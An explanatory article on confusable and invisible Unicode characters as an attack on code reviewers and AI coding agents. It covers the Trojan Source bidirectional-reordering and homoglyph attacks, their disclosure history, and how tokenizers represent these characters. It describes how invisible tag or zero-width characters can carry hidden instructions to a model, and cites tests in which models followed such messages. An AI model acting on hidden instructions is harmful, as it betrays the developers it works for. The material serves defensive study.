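# Confusable and invisible character attacks on AI coding agents

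## What are confusable and invisible characters, and why does code contain them?

Confusable and invisible character attacks exploit differences between how text looks on a screen and what a computer has stored. Some characters look almost identical to others, some are invisible, and a few change the order in which surrounding text appears. These characters have ordinary uses, and most programming languages allow them somewhere in a source file. An attacker can use them to show a human reviewer one version of the code while passing a different one to a compiler (which translates source code into a form a machine can run) or to a language model working on the code.

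The Python statement `scope = 10` stores the number 10 under the name "scope". A person reading it recognizes the characters by their shapes. Python's compiler works with code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, and reads the "o" as U+006F. A language model receives the statement as a sequence of tokens, units that usually cover a piece of a word or a few bytes. If someone replaces the Latin "o" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, U+043E, a person sees no change, but Python reads the name as a different variable, and the model's input changes too.

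| | With Latin "o" | With Cyrillic "о" |
|---|---|---|
| On screen | scope | scоpe |
| Code points | U+0073 U+0063 U+006F U+0070 U+0065 | U+0073 U+0063 U+043E U+0070 U+0065 |
| Bytes in the file | 73 63 6F 70 65 | 73 63 D0 BE 70 65 |

The example comes from *Unicode-related Security Considerations for Python* (Viktorin, 2021), which gives two more spellings of the same word, one with a Greek "o" and one entirely in Cyrillic letters. Python treats all four spellings as separate names.

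### Code points, glyphs and bytes

Unicode is the standard that nearly all modern software uses to represent writing. It has room for 1,114,112 code points, according to *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard published by the Unicode Consortium. People write code points in hexadecimal after "U+". A code point identifies a character but doesn't specify its appearance. The font supplies the shape on the screen, which is called a glyph.

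The Unicode standard does not define fonts, so whether two characters look alike depends partly on the font used to display them. Programmers' fonts usually draw the digit 1 and the small letter l quite differently, but few fonts visibly distinguish a Latin "o" from a Cyrillic one. Characters and glyphs also don't correspond one to one. The Cyrillic letter "п" customarily has different italic shapes in Russia and Serbia, and a single emoji can take several code points.

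Files and networks carry bytes, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes. The usual rule is UTF-8. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) cites a figure showing that 98.3% of websites used it in July 2024. UTF-8 uses one to four bytes for each code point. The letter A takes one byte, the pound sign two, the euro sign three, and the mathematical double-struck capital A four. The one-byte characters are exactly those of ASCII, the old American set of unaccented letters, digits, punctuation and control codes.

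A simple program can find every non-ASCII character in a file, because none of them uses a byte from the ASCII range. Deciding which of them belong there is harder. The search would also miss confusable and invisible characters that are ASCII, such as a digit 1 in place of an l, or a backspace.

### Four families of characters

Confusable characters are characters that readers easily mistake for one another. Homoglyphs are the extreme case, with identical or nearly identical glyphs. Unicode avoids duplicates within a script, so the letter Y has one code point whether the text is French, German or English. But it gives lookalikes from different scripts separate code points. The Unicode Consortium's example is the Latin, Cyrillic and Greek "o". Many older encodings distinguished such lookalikes, and merging them would have lost that information. Merging would also make it harder to convert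 capitals to lowercase. Three different characters look like a capital D with a bar, but their lowercase forms differ, so if they shared one code point, software could not determine which lowercase letter to produce.

Confusable characters also get into code by accident. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) describes a programmer who wants to name a class `HTTPОтвет`, from the Russian for "response". The programmer types "HTTP", forgets to switch keyboards, and starts the Russian word in Latin letters. On noticing the mistake, the programmer deletes the letters that look wrong and continues in Cyrillic, but leaves the Latin "O" because it looks right. Later, when the programmer types the name correctly, the compiler reports that no such class exists, and "no amount of time spent looking at the code will reveal it". The same can happen in a project whose names are all in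 English, if people write its comments in Russian.

Invisible characters normally produce no visible mark. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes their uses, most of which are in writing systems that English speakers rarely encounter. Thai and Khmer do not put visible spaces between words, so a zero-width space marks where software may break a line. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control how neighbouring letters connect. Persian spelling sometimes needs them, and in Indic scripts they select between different forms of a consonant. Software that strips them from all text can therefore remove distinctions that matter to readers of those languages.

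Emoji also use the zero-width joiner. Di Cristofaro shows that the face with spiral eyes, which looks like one character, consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, a joiner and a "dizzy" symbol. Without the joiner, a device would show two pictures.

Variation selectors are another kind of invisible character that matters a good deal for language models. A variation selector follows another character and indicates which form of it to display, such as the plain or colourful version of a symbol. The Unicode Consortium recognises only the combinations on its published lists. In 2026, one of its technical committees decided to clarify the acceptable uses of variation selectors because outside specifications included proposals to use them to add invisible metadata to plain text.

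Tag characters are invisible characters in the block U+E0000 to U+E007F, which mirrors the basic Latin characters. Unicode's designers meant them for labelling the language of a passage, but found the scheme complicated and unnecessary and deprecated it in version 5.1. Versions 8.0 and 9.0 brought most of them back for use inside certain emoji. They are designed to express only tags, never text, but they can still spell out invisible words because they parallel the Latin alphabet.

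Bidirectional control characters are also invisible, but they form their own family because they can change the display order of the text around them. Computers store text in logical order, roughly the order in which someone types it. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left on the screen, while numbers and English words inside them run from left to right, so Unicode defines a Bidirectional Algorithm for working out the display order. The algorithm infers direction from the characters themselves, but sometimes that is not enough to produce a legible line. Unicode therefore includes twelve control characters that writers can use to control the direction.

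Invisible characters can correct a misleading display of code. Suppose a line tests whether `x` plus a variable with a Hebrew name equals 1. When software displays the line as ordinary text, the part from the Hebrew name to the number runs right to left, so the line seems to compare `x + 1` with the variable. Leroy and Davis show that one invisible left-to-right mark after the name restores the correct order, even in a terminal with no support for programming languages.

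The last family, deletion characters, comes from older machines. Unicode includes 65 control codes, among them backspace and delete, for compatibility with earlier standards, and mostly leaves their meaning to the application. Viktorin explains that in common terminals, a backspace moves the cursor back one place, and the next character overwrites the one already there. A file containing the letters "cat", a backspace and an "r" therefore appears as "car", although all five code points are still in the file. A carriage return can hide more text in a similar way, because it moves the cursor to the start of the line and lets later text cover earlier text.

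### Why programming languages admit them

Python once restricted identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, to ASCII. Von Löwis (2007), in *Supporting Non-ASCII Identifiers*, proposed lifting this restriction in Python 3.0, arguing that many programmers do not know English well, or even the Latin alphabet, and find code in their own language clearer than code full of doubtful translations. A later proposal by the developers of Rust, another programming language, quoted this reasoning almost word for word and added that classrooms, in-house projects and mathematical notation would also benefit.

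The security objection dates from the original proposal. Von Löwis's document includes a summary of the debate in which Ka-Ping Yee warned that Python would become open to "a new class of security exploits" and that submitted changes would be much harder to inspect. Python's developers went ahead but kept the standard library to ASCII. Rust's developers also kept their own code to ASCII and recommended that open-source packages do the same, but left private projects free to use any script.

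Programming languages differ in which characters they allow in identifiers and whether they normalize them, meaning convert them to a standard form. Python does, so `xⁿ` and `xn` are the same name. When Rust's developers wrote their proposal, JavaScript and Java did not normalize identifiers. Go accepted letters and digits but not the combining marks that Hindi needs, while C++ allowed nearly every character not reserved for its own syntax. A pair of lookalike or equivalent names could therefore be treated as the same name in one language, as two different names in another, and as an error in a third.

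Programming languages allow even more characters in strings and comments, because a string, the text that a program handles as data, may have to hold an Arabic error message or an emoji, and a comment is a note from one person to another. *Unicode Format-Control Characters*, a section of the JavaScript standard, allows every invisible formatting character in both because these characters help with editing and display. Python allows bidirectional control characters in strings and comments but not in identifiers. Viktorin judges that this restriction limits what someone can do with them but does not make them harmless.

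Requiring every name to be in ASCII therefore solves only part of the problem. Leroy and Davis point out that most of the problems they describe remain even where non-ASCII characters occur only in strings and comments. Viktorin doubts that the Python language could solve such problems without excessive restrictions, and would leave them to code editors, review tools and the policies of individual projects. That seems right for a language with users all over the world, but it makes protection depend on the reader's tools, which were built for people.

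### Lookalike domain names

The first widely known attacks of this kind targeted web addresses rather than source code. Addresses originally used a small part of ASCII, and even then people could imitate a name by typing "rn" for "m" or a capital I for a small l. Internationalized domain names allowed other alphabets, which made much closer imitations possible. In December 2001 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, two researchers at the Technion in Israel, described what they called the homograph attack. They demonstrated it by registering a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. In 2005 a speaker at the hacker conference ShmooCon demonstrated an address that looked like PayPal's but contained a Cyrillic "а" and led to a different site.

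Registries and browser makers responded mainly by restricting domain names that mix alphabets. This is harder to do for code. A domain name is short, and a registry can refuse to register it. A source file may contain thousands of names and messages, often in more than one script for legitimate reasons, and anyone who can propose a change to a project can propose a file.

### Coding agents and the two aims of an attack

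A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and edit files, run commands, or handle issues (bug reports) and pull requests (proposed changes). Much of what it reads comes from strangers. When a developer asks it to fix a bug, for example, it will open documentation, other people's packages and the bug report.

This exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. The attack is possible because the developer's request and the file's contents both reach the model as tokens. Developers can label the request as a command and the file as data, and can train a model to respect those labels, but the model still has to interpret the text to tell them apart. A compiler has no comparable weakness because it doesn't treat the text of comments as instructions.

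Attackers can use unusual characters with two aims, one of which is to make code mean something other than it appears to mean. *Avoiding Source Code Spoofing* (Davis, Leroy and colleagues, 2022) describes Trojan Source, the best-known research on this, as a mismatch between the program a developer thinks they see and the one the compiler processes. For example, a C function in Leroy and Davis's document appears to set every cell in a table of numbers to zero, using one loop inside another. The inner loop counts with a Cyrillic "і", but the line that sets each cell to zero uses the outer loop's Latin "i", so the function clears only the cells on the diagonal.

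The victim here is whoever approves the code, which may now be a model. A model that receives the file as text doesn't rely on how the letters look on a screen, so it might detect the odd letter at once. It might also miss it, as people miss spelling mistakes, because the surrounding code makes the intended meaning obvious.

The other aim is to hide instructions for a model. These instructions don't have to affect a program, so they can be in a comment, a documentation page or a bug report. They are written in invisible characters, so a person sees only an ordinary sentence or an empty space. This makes indirect prompt injection harder to catch, because developers can't see the suspicious instructions. The attack works only if the software around the model passes the characters along and the model recovers the message and acts on it, whereas disguised code only has to get past review and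 run.

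## What did the Trojan Source research show?

Trojan Source is a way of writing a program so that a compiler interprets it differently from the person checking it. Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, made it public on 1 November 2021. Their USENIX Security paper, *Trojan Source* (2023), gives the full account. They wrote on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper that the idea came from their earlier work, in which they used lookalike letters and directional characters to break machine translation and toxic-content filters.

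### How the display and the program come apart

The main attack uses bidirectional control characters, which change the display order of text but not its stored order. If someone stores "abc" between controls that force right-to-left display, a person sees "cba" but a program still receives "abc". Some controls also group characters into a block that moves as one unit. Boucher and Anderson could display a line's characters in almost any order by nesting these blocks, although the effect stops at the end of the line.

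Random rearrangement would achieve little, because a reviewer would notice a scrambled line and most compilers reject control characters in the middle of code. But nearly every language allows them in strings and in comments, which the compiler skips. If an attacker puts the control characters only in those places, the compiler accepts the file.

The display rules ignore where a comment or string ends, so a control character inside a comment can make part of the comment appear where code should be, or make working code look like part of the comment. The attacker must arrange the text so that the displayed line also reads as ordinary code. Boucher and Anderson summed up the result as "we anagram program A into program B".

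The Trojan Source paper describes three patterns. In one, called an "early return", a command that ends a function appears to be part of a comment. The paper's Python example is a function that should subtract 50 from a bank balance of 100. The word "return" appears to be inside the note at the top of the function, but in the order the characters are stored, the note ends just before that word. Python therefore runs the command and exits the function without subtracting the money.

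"Commenting-out" does the reverse, making text inside a comment look like working code. In a C example, the reviewer sees a check that prints a message only for administrators. The check is inside a comment, so the program prints the message for everyone.

A "stretched string" contains text that appears to come after it. In the JavaScript example, the code appears to compare someone's access level with the word "user", followed by a comment explaining the comparison. The apparent comment is part of the string, so the two values don't match and the program treats an ordinary user as an administrator. Boucher and Anderson point out that putting an invisible character or a homoglyph inside the string would be a simpler way to make the comparison fail.

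The 2021 announcement covered C, C++, C#, JavaScript, Java, Rust, Go and Python. The 2023 paper added SQL, Bash, Assembly and Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. In each language, the researchers wrote a small program that printed "You are an admin." although its source code appeared to print nothing. In C and languages with similar comments, the early-return pattern looked odd because the mark that closes a comment appeared backwards. Only Python and SQL allowed all three patterns in normally styled code. Solidity's compiler was the only one that already had a defence against directional controls, and it missed some of them.

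Boucher and Anderson got the same results with two text standards besides Unicode, one Chinese and one Israeli, because any standard that mixes writing directions needs a way to control display order.

What a reviewer saw depended on the software. In October 2021, Boucher and Anderson opened their examples in common code editors and on the code-hosting websites GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket, using Windows, macOS and Ubuntu. All three websites displayed the deceptive version in most browsers, as did the editor Visual Studio Code. The editor vim showed the control characters as numbers by default, which exposed the attack. Many editors also colour comments differently from code, and some of the attacks produced odd colouring in some editors. Boucher and Anderson expected most developers to overlook it, but they did not test this on reviewers. Their examples therefore prove that the display and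 the program can differ, but don't establish how often a careful reader would be fooled.

### Lookalike function names

The second attack uses look-alike letters and needs no reordering. Boucher and Anderson defined two functions whose names both looked like `sayHello`, one with a Latin "H" and the other with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape. A line that seems to call one function can then run the other. This worked in every language they tested except Assembly and Solidity, although it also depended on the compiler. For C and C++, the GNU compilers rejected the test programs, while clang accepted them. Rust's compiler built the program but warned that the name contained confusable letters from mixed scripts.

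A harmful version could imitate a function that scrambles passwords before a website stores them. The imitation would send the password to the attacker and then return the correct result, so ordinary tests would pass. The attacker has to get the imitation into a package the program loads and make the program call it by its lookalike name. A reviewer might quickly approve that call because it looks like a call to a familiar function.

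Invisible characters in function names were much less useful because nearly all the compilers rejected them. After the research became public, open-source contributors found that invisible characters could also split the mark that ends a comment. The comment then continues past the point where it seems to stop, and the code below that point never runs.

### The scan of public code

Boucher and Anderson wanted to know whether anyone had already used the reordering attack. GitHub helped by searching all the source code in public commits (recorded changes to a project) that it had received between January and mid-October 2021. The search looked for directional controls opened inside a comment or string and not closed.

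Of more than a billion commits, 7,444 matched. They led to 2,096 different files that were still public, and 98.8% of the results were false positives. Some were badly formed strings in right-to-left languages. Others had a control character at the start of a file path, and the researchers suspected that faulty developer tools had inserted most of the characters.

The other 1.2% used techniques similar to Trojan Source, though often for harmless reasons. One was an example in Slither, a tool that checks blockchain contracts for this kind of deception. Several JavaScript files used directional characters to make their code hard to read, and other projects generated misleading file names. Two came from organisations that had received the researchers' confidential report and begun experimenting with the attack in public.

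So the scan found no attack on a real project, but it covered less than ten months of public code and did not look for confusable function names or other invisible characters. Rust's developers made a narrower but more complete search of every package version ever published on crates.io, the main Rust package site. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) reports that five packages contained the directional characters, none of them maliciously.

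### Disclosure and the first responses

The researchers sent their first private reports on 25 July 2021 and agreed to publish nothing for 99 days. They eventually contacted nineteen companies and organisations that maintained compilers, editors or code-hosting sites. All nineteen confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws, but only five paid, and their payments averaged $2,246.

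Several recipients closed the report quickly because it did not resemble a familiar type of flaw. Reports that named a specific product at risk got further. A CVE number, which identifies an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, also helped, but the affected supplier normally requests one, and these attacks affected more than one supplier. Boucher and Anderson went to MITRE, which issues numbers when no other organisation will. On 18 October it assigned CVE-2021-42574 to the reordering attack and CVE-2021-42694 to the homoglyph attack.

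CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, had by then given the affected companies a private place to discuss the problem. A follow-up paper, *Talking Trojan* (2022), compared how firms and nonprofits had handled the reports. The researchers warned on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that commercial reward programmes and shared disclosure platforms have conflicting incentives, which could be dangerous when one flaw affects many products.

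The first public responses varied a good deal:

| Software | First response |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Error by default, from version 1.56.1 |
| GCC, the GNU compilers | Warning, on by default |
| LLVM, which includes clang | Check in a separate tool, with no compiler warning |
| Java | No change to the language |
| Node.js, which runs JavaScript | No check when a program runs |
| GitHub | Warning banner, and control characters shown as code points |
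| Bitbucket | Control characters shown as code points |
| GitLab and Visual Studio Code | Control characters and possible homoglyphs made visible |
| Emacs | Suspicious use of control characters highlighted |

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) advised developers to open a flagged file in an editor that reveals hidden characters and check that the characters were necessary. Developers who had used them deliberately and correctly could ignore the warning banner.

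Projects also began checking their own code. Schindelin (2021) proposed an automatic check for directional formatting in the source code of Git, which most developers use to track changes. Linux kernel developers exchange many changes by email, and Ryabitsev (2021) added a check to b4, a tool that handles those messages. It warns when a line contains control characters but no letters from a right-to-left language. This is a sensible compromise because plain C almost never needs the controls, though Hebrew or Arabic text may.

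The Java team declined to act because it considered the attack a problem for code editors. CERT/CC's public notice, *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters* (Yarbrough, 2021), quotes more detailed reasons from the Node.js developers. The JavaScript standard requires support for these characters, so Node.js has to accept them. JavaScript programs can also load a file while running, when blocking it might stop a working service and a warning might go unread. Node.js would also have to repeat the check every time the program ran. The developers recommended scanning the files before release.

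The CERT/CC notice lists three of its sixteen suppliers as "affected", two as "not affected" and eleven as "unknown". The eleven include GitLab, Microsoft and the GNU compilers, all of which released defences, so an "unknown" status does not show that a supplier refused to act.

### Who should fix it?

Boucher and Anderson accepted that, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the languages, whose rules permit the characters. They still wanted compilers to act, because a compiler that rejects the characters protects everyone who uses it. They compared the characters to `gets`, a notoriously unsafe C function that most C compilers warn against using.

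The Trojan Source paper proposed two versions of the rule. The simpler one bans directional controls from source code altogether. Programmers whose software has to print these characters could write them as escape sequences, which are visible codes that stand for a character. The milder version bans only controls that are still open at the end of a comment or string. Controls closed before that point can't affect how the surrounding code is displayed, and people can still write comments in Hebrew or Arabic.

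Rust's developers adopted a strict rule, though they said the problem was "not a flaw in rustc", their compiler. LLVM's developers put their checks in a separate tool because they were concerned about the compiler's speed.

Russ Cox, who led the development of Go at the time, thought compilers were the wrong place for any fix. In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), he argued that too many other programs also read text containing comments and strings. For example, the Rust update protected Rust source files, but as far as he could tell, the trick still worked in the configuration file for Rust's build tool. Every build system has such files, and changing every program that reads them would be endless work. But most projects use one review website and a few editors, so Cox wanted those to make suspicious characters visible.

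Poyarekar (2021) argued similarly on a security mailing list that calling compilers "impacted" misunderstood the issue, since display is the job of a user interface. He also feared that crude checks would end up allowing only ASCII, a step backwards for everyone who writes code in another script.

The Unicode Consortium also objected to the blame, because MITRE had issued both CVE numbers against the Unicode standard. The records in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2021-42574* and *CVE-2021-42694*, were labeled "disputed" for a time and still include the Consortium's description. The Consortium wrote that the problem arises from the nature of international text and affects the applications that display it. It added that it had already documented this class of problem and published guidance on it.

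Cox is right that a compiler check leaves other files exposed, but a compiler error stops the build even if the reviewer noticed nothing. A warning on a review website helps only if the reviewer uses that website and pays attention. The two measures cover different failures, and neither takes much effort. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2021) that the attack has "a very easy signature to scan for". That is true of directional controls, but lookalike function names are harder to detect because they consist of ordinary letters.

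### How serious was it?

Cox considered the Krebs on Security headline, "'Trojan Source' Bug Threatens the Security of All Code", breathless. He also denied that the attack was new, and linked to examples in Go from 2017, Rust from 2018, C++ from 2019 and Ruby from 2020. David A. Wheeler, whose message Bressers (2021) quotes, called the attack a special case of "underhanded code", meaning code written to mislead reviewers, and traced that idea to a programming contest in 2004. Boucher and Anderson later found an older report of a similar trick in the Go project, which had not led to a fix. Their research added evidence that the attack worked across most major languages and that almost nobody had defended against it.

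The official ratings also disagree, but they measure different things. Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-42574* (2021) rates the severity of the reordering attack at 8.3 out of 10, which counts as high. The score reflects the great damage a successful attack could do, as well as the difficulty of succeeding and the need for a victim's cooperation. Debian's *CVE-2021-42574* page lists the same flaw as "unimportant" in its Rust package. Debian was judging how much the flaw mattered for one compiler package, and that compiler was working as designed.

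Opinions also differed on how difficult the attack would be. In *‘Trojan Source’ a Threat to All Source Code, Languages* (Burt, 2021), Alexey Vishnyakov of the security company Positive Technologies said that preparing a working attack could take weeks or even a year. That estimate seems too high, given the working examples in twelve languages. But those were toy programs, and a deceptive change to a large project would also have to make sense to its maintainers.

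Jake Williams, a co-founder of the security company BreachQuest, doubted that the research made any difference to many organisations. He told Burt that an attacker must already be able to change source code that the victim will compile, which is serious in itself, and that Trojan Source only makes the change harder to find in review. An organisation that doesn't review the code before compiling it would have missed an undisguised backdoor too, so it is no less secure than before.

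Cox added that even projects that accept changes from strangers rarely review those changes closely enough to make this trick necessary. He cited event-stream, a JavaScript package that an attacker took over by gaining its maintainer's trust. The attacker put malicious code only in a compressed version of a file, and the developers of Copay, a program that used the package, missed it. Cox also argued that an attacker who can change code can find subtler methods that are easier to pass off as mistakes.

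Anderson told Krebs on Security that the attack was bad news for projects such as Linux and WebKit, the software underlying Apple's Safari browser. These projects accept contributions from strangers, review them by hand and put them into critical code. A company that uses this code without reading it depends on those reviewers and receives any malicious change they miss. Boucher and Anderson also described a route that requires no contribution. Directional controls usually survive copying and pasting, so a developer who copies an example from a website may bring a hidden flaw into a protected project.

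This answers Williams's objection for anyone who relies on another project's reviewers. It answers Cox less well, because those reviewers miss many ordinary bugs, though they do catch some. Boucher and Anderson cite a case in which experienced developers spotted an attempt to plant a backdoor in the Unix kernel by changing a double equals sign to a single one. Their experience would have helped much less if the display had hidden the change.

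### When the reader is a model

All these arguments concern a person reading code on a screen. A coding agent usually opens a file as text, and its model receives the characters in their stored order, as a compiler does. In the Python example, the model therefore receives the "return" command after the end of the note, where it is stored. The rearrangement that deceives a person doesn't occur unless the model is working from a screenshot.

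Reading code in its stored order removes one cause of error, but the model still has to interpret a line that contains unusual characters and may read oddly in that order. Stored order also doesn't help with a lookalike function name, which differs from the real one by a single letter. A person who approves the agent's work may also see a different program from the one the model read. When GitHub (2025) extended its warning to hidden text in general, it said that such characters could cause code to be interpreted differently from how it appears, "especially by AI".

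## How does tokenization represent a confusable or invisible character?

Before text reaches a language model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each token with a number. Whether the model can distinguish a Cyrillic "о" from a Latin "o", or detect an invisible character, depends first on how the tokenizer handles those characters.

### From text to numbers

*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) defines a tokenizer as a fixed vocabulary of short byte strings and a function that cuts any text into strings from that vocabulary. Many current models use byte-level byte-pair encoding.

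Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model. They take a large collection of text as UTF-8 bytes and start with 256 tokens, one for each value a byte can have. A program finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often, merges them into a new token and gives it the next free number. It then recounts and merges again until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. For example, "t" and "h" might become "th", and later "th" and "e" might become "the".

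The tokenizer converts new text to bytes and applies the learned merges in order. Common words usually become one token, while rare ones remain in several pieces. Most tokenizers split the text at spaces and punctuation before merging, and no merge can cross those splits. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this prevents even a phrase as common as "New York" from becoming a single token.

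The blog post *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* notes that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o can represent any Unicode text with 200,019 tokens, even though Unicode has more than a million code points. It can do so because every character consists of bytes, and the 256 starting tokens cover every possible byte. A character too rare to have its own token remains a sequence of byte tokens, so an uncommon character can take two or three tokens, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*.

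Finally, the model uses each token's number to look up a vector in a table, and it calculates with that vector. A vector is a list of numbers adjusted during training. The token's number contains no information about spelling or shape, so the model has to learn from its training text how tokens relate to one another.

### What one Cyrillic letter does

UTF-8 stores the Latin "a" as one byte, 61, and the Cyrillic "а" as two, D0 B0. The Latin "o" also takes one byte and the Cyrillic "о" two, so `scope` is one byte longer when spelled with the Cyrillic letter. The table shows how an invented tokenizer with five merges processes both spellings.

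| Merge | With Latin "o" | With Cyrillic "о" |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 73, 63, 6F, 70, 65 | 73, 63, D0, BE, 70, 65 |
| s + c | sc, o, p, e | sc, D0, BE, p, e |
| p + e | sc, o, pe | sc, D0, BE, pe |
| o + pe | sc, ope | no change |
| sc + ope | scope | no change |
| D0 + BE | no change | sc, о, pe |

The normal spelling becomes one token. In the altered word, "pe" has no Latin "o" to join, so the tokenizer never forms "ope" and can't go on to form "scope". A real tokenizer has many thousands of merges and may split the word elsewhere, but the altered word still doesn't become the usual token, for the same reason. In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, the developer paultendo gives the example of "assumes", which is normally one token but breaks into pieces if its first letter is Cyrillic.

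A tokenizer may also split the Cyrillic letter itself. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) explains that tokenizers learn fewer and shorter merges for Cyrillic because their training text is mostly English. *Writing-System-Level Tokenizer Adaptation for Byte-Level BPE* (2026) describes a token that combines a space with D0, the first byte of many Cyrillic letters. When a word begins with one of those letters, the token can end halfway through the letter, which then can't be identified without the next token.

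Small character edits can change a large share of a text's tokens. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared character edits with whole-word edits, using five tokenizers. At the same noise level, the word edits changed the token sequence by about 10% of its length, while the character edits changed it by 66% to 86%. The character edits were general errors rather than Cyrillic lookalikes. However, paultendo cites an earlier study, *SilverSpeak*, in which replacing 10% of a text's characters with lookalikes changed 70% of its tokens in an OpenAI tokenizer.

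Lookalike characters also increase the number of tokens in a text. In a test by paultendo, a 95-line contract took 881 tokens in its normal form and 4,567 after lookalikes had replaced 57% of its characters. Other unusual text has a similar effect. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) shifted each letter of a 613-character passage three places in the alphabet, which raised its GPT-4o token count from 128 to 294. They use this effect to filter suspicious prompts. But the contract is an extreme case, and a single altered letter in a source file would hardly change the token count.

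### Tokenizers that remove the difference

Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025), in *UTF-8 Plumbing*, sorted well-known models by how their tokenizers handle bytes. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, the Qwen models and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenizers, whose tokens can contain any string of bytes. Llama 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use "byte fallback". Their ordinary tokens contain only whole characters, but they also have single-byte tokens for anything else. Gemma 3, for instance, uses three byte tokens for ꙮ, a rare Cyrillic form of the letter "O".

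Both designs can represent any character, but some other tokenizer designs can't. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older Google model, replaces text it can't represent with a general "unknown" token. The model can't distinguish between two characters that both become this token.

Some tokenizers also normalize text before splitting it into tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues compared fourteen tokenizers and found that ten did not normalize characters. Two used NFC, which mainly combines a letter and a separate accent into one code point where possible. Without this step, a vocabulary can contain two tokens that both look like "é". The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, used the more aggressive NFKC, which also converts decorative letters to plain ones. Only the XGLM and mBERT tokenizers removed zero-width characters or replaced them with ordinary ones.

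A tokenizer that first converts two lookalike strings to the same text will give them the same tokens, so Firestone and colleagues are too broad in writing that all tokenizers would give different tokens to strings that look the same but have different code points. Their claim does hold for `scope` written with a Cyrillic "о", which even NFKC leaves unchanged. In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, a study of watermarks hidden in text, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 93% of lookalike pairs from different scripts remained distinct after NFKC.

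### Recognizing, repairing and copying

A text model normally receives different tokens for two function names that both look like `sayHello`, so in principle it can tell them apart.

But training also teaches a model to ignore many differences between tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, and that Gemma 2's tokenizer also has separate tokens for capitalized forms. A model has to learn that these are all the same word. Its training text also contains many spelling mistakes, and it usually predicts the text after a mistake better if it identifies the intended word. This training could also lead it to treat a name with one Cyrillic letter as the familiar English name.

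Research on model internals suggests how this might happen. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) examined words that a tokenizer normally splits and words that the researchers split artificially. In both cases, the model built a representation of the whole word, mostly in the early and middle layers. In the first two layers, a split word's last token drew heavily on the pieces before it. The researchers concluded that models have an "inner lexicon" of words they can recognize from their parts. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) describes this reassembly as a core computation that a model must get right on nearly every input.

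In the 2024 study, the researchers could never recover 23% of the split words from the model's internal state at the last token. The artificially split words still contained the right bytes, whereas a word with a substituted Cyrillic letter does not. The research therefore offers a plausible mechanism for repairing lookalikes, but no direct evidence that models repair them this way.

The models' answers provide some evidence. *The new DDoS*, by paultendo, tested whether an AI contract-review tool would skip a clause if someone changed a letter in "liability". The tests covered four models, three document types and more than 130 requests. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every substitution correctly, even with 57% of the characters replaced, but gave no sign that the text was unusual. paultendo offers a tool that removes such characters and so has an interest in the problem. The tests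 also used ordinary documents, in which the surrounding sentences make the intended word clear. The next section covers tests on code.

Silently repairing a word is usually helpful in a contract, but in code it can change the program. Suppose a file defines a variable as `scоpe`, with a Cyrillic `о`, and an agent adds a line that uses it. If the model writes the name in Latin letters, Python will treat it as a different variable. If the model copies the Cyrillic letter, the program will work, but the disguised name will appear on another line. Either way, the developer won't learn about the Cyrillic letter unless the model's output mentions it.

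### Text that no person sees

A tokenizer processes invisible characters the same way it processes visible ones. *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. The file also has twelve invisible tag characters between the brackets, which spell "LANGUAGE LOG". Each takes four bytes, so the invisible text occupies 48 of the file's 51 bytes. A font draws nothing for these characters, but a byte-level tokenizer works from the bytes and produces tokens for all of them.

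A byte-level tokenizer can represent tag characters even if its training data contained none, because it has a token for every byte. Training data matters more for the model's ability to connect those tokens with the letters they mirror. Language Log quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who wrote in January 2024 that training data seemed to have contained tag characters, "and now tokenizers can deal with them". This is a reasonable explanation for the model's ability to make that connection, but Rehberger inferred it from how the models behaved.

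A model that finds no message in invisible characters may still lose track of the visible words around them, so the characters can cause problems even when nobody intends them as instructions.

Tokenization might also explain why models from different companies respond differently to invisible characters. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that GPT-5.2 was better at following hidden messages in zero-width characters, while Claude Opus 4 was better with tag characters. Graves suggests that OpenAI's tokenizers may keep zero-width characters distinct but merge tag characters, and that Anthropic's may do the reverse. Graves did not inspect either company's tokenizer vocabulary and calls this explanation "a testable hypothesis".

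Part of Graves's suggestion is easy to check, because OpenAI publishes vocabularies for its models. Altıntaş and colleagues list GPT-4o's tokenizer as keeping zero-width characters as tokens, which agrees with it. But ten of the other tokenizers they compared do the same, so this alone can't explain why OpenAI's models stand out. Graves also mentions training data as a possible cause.

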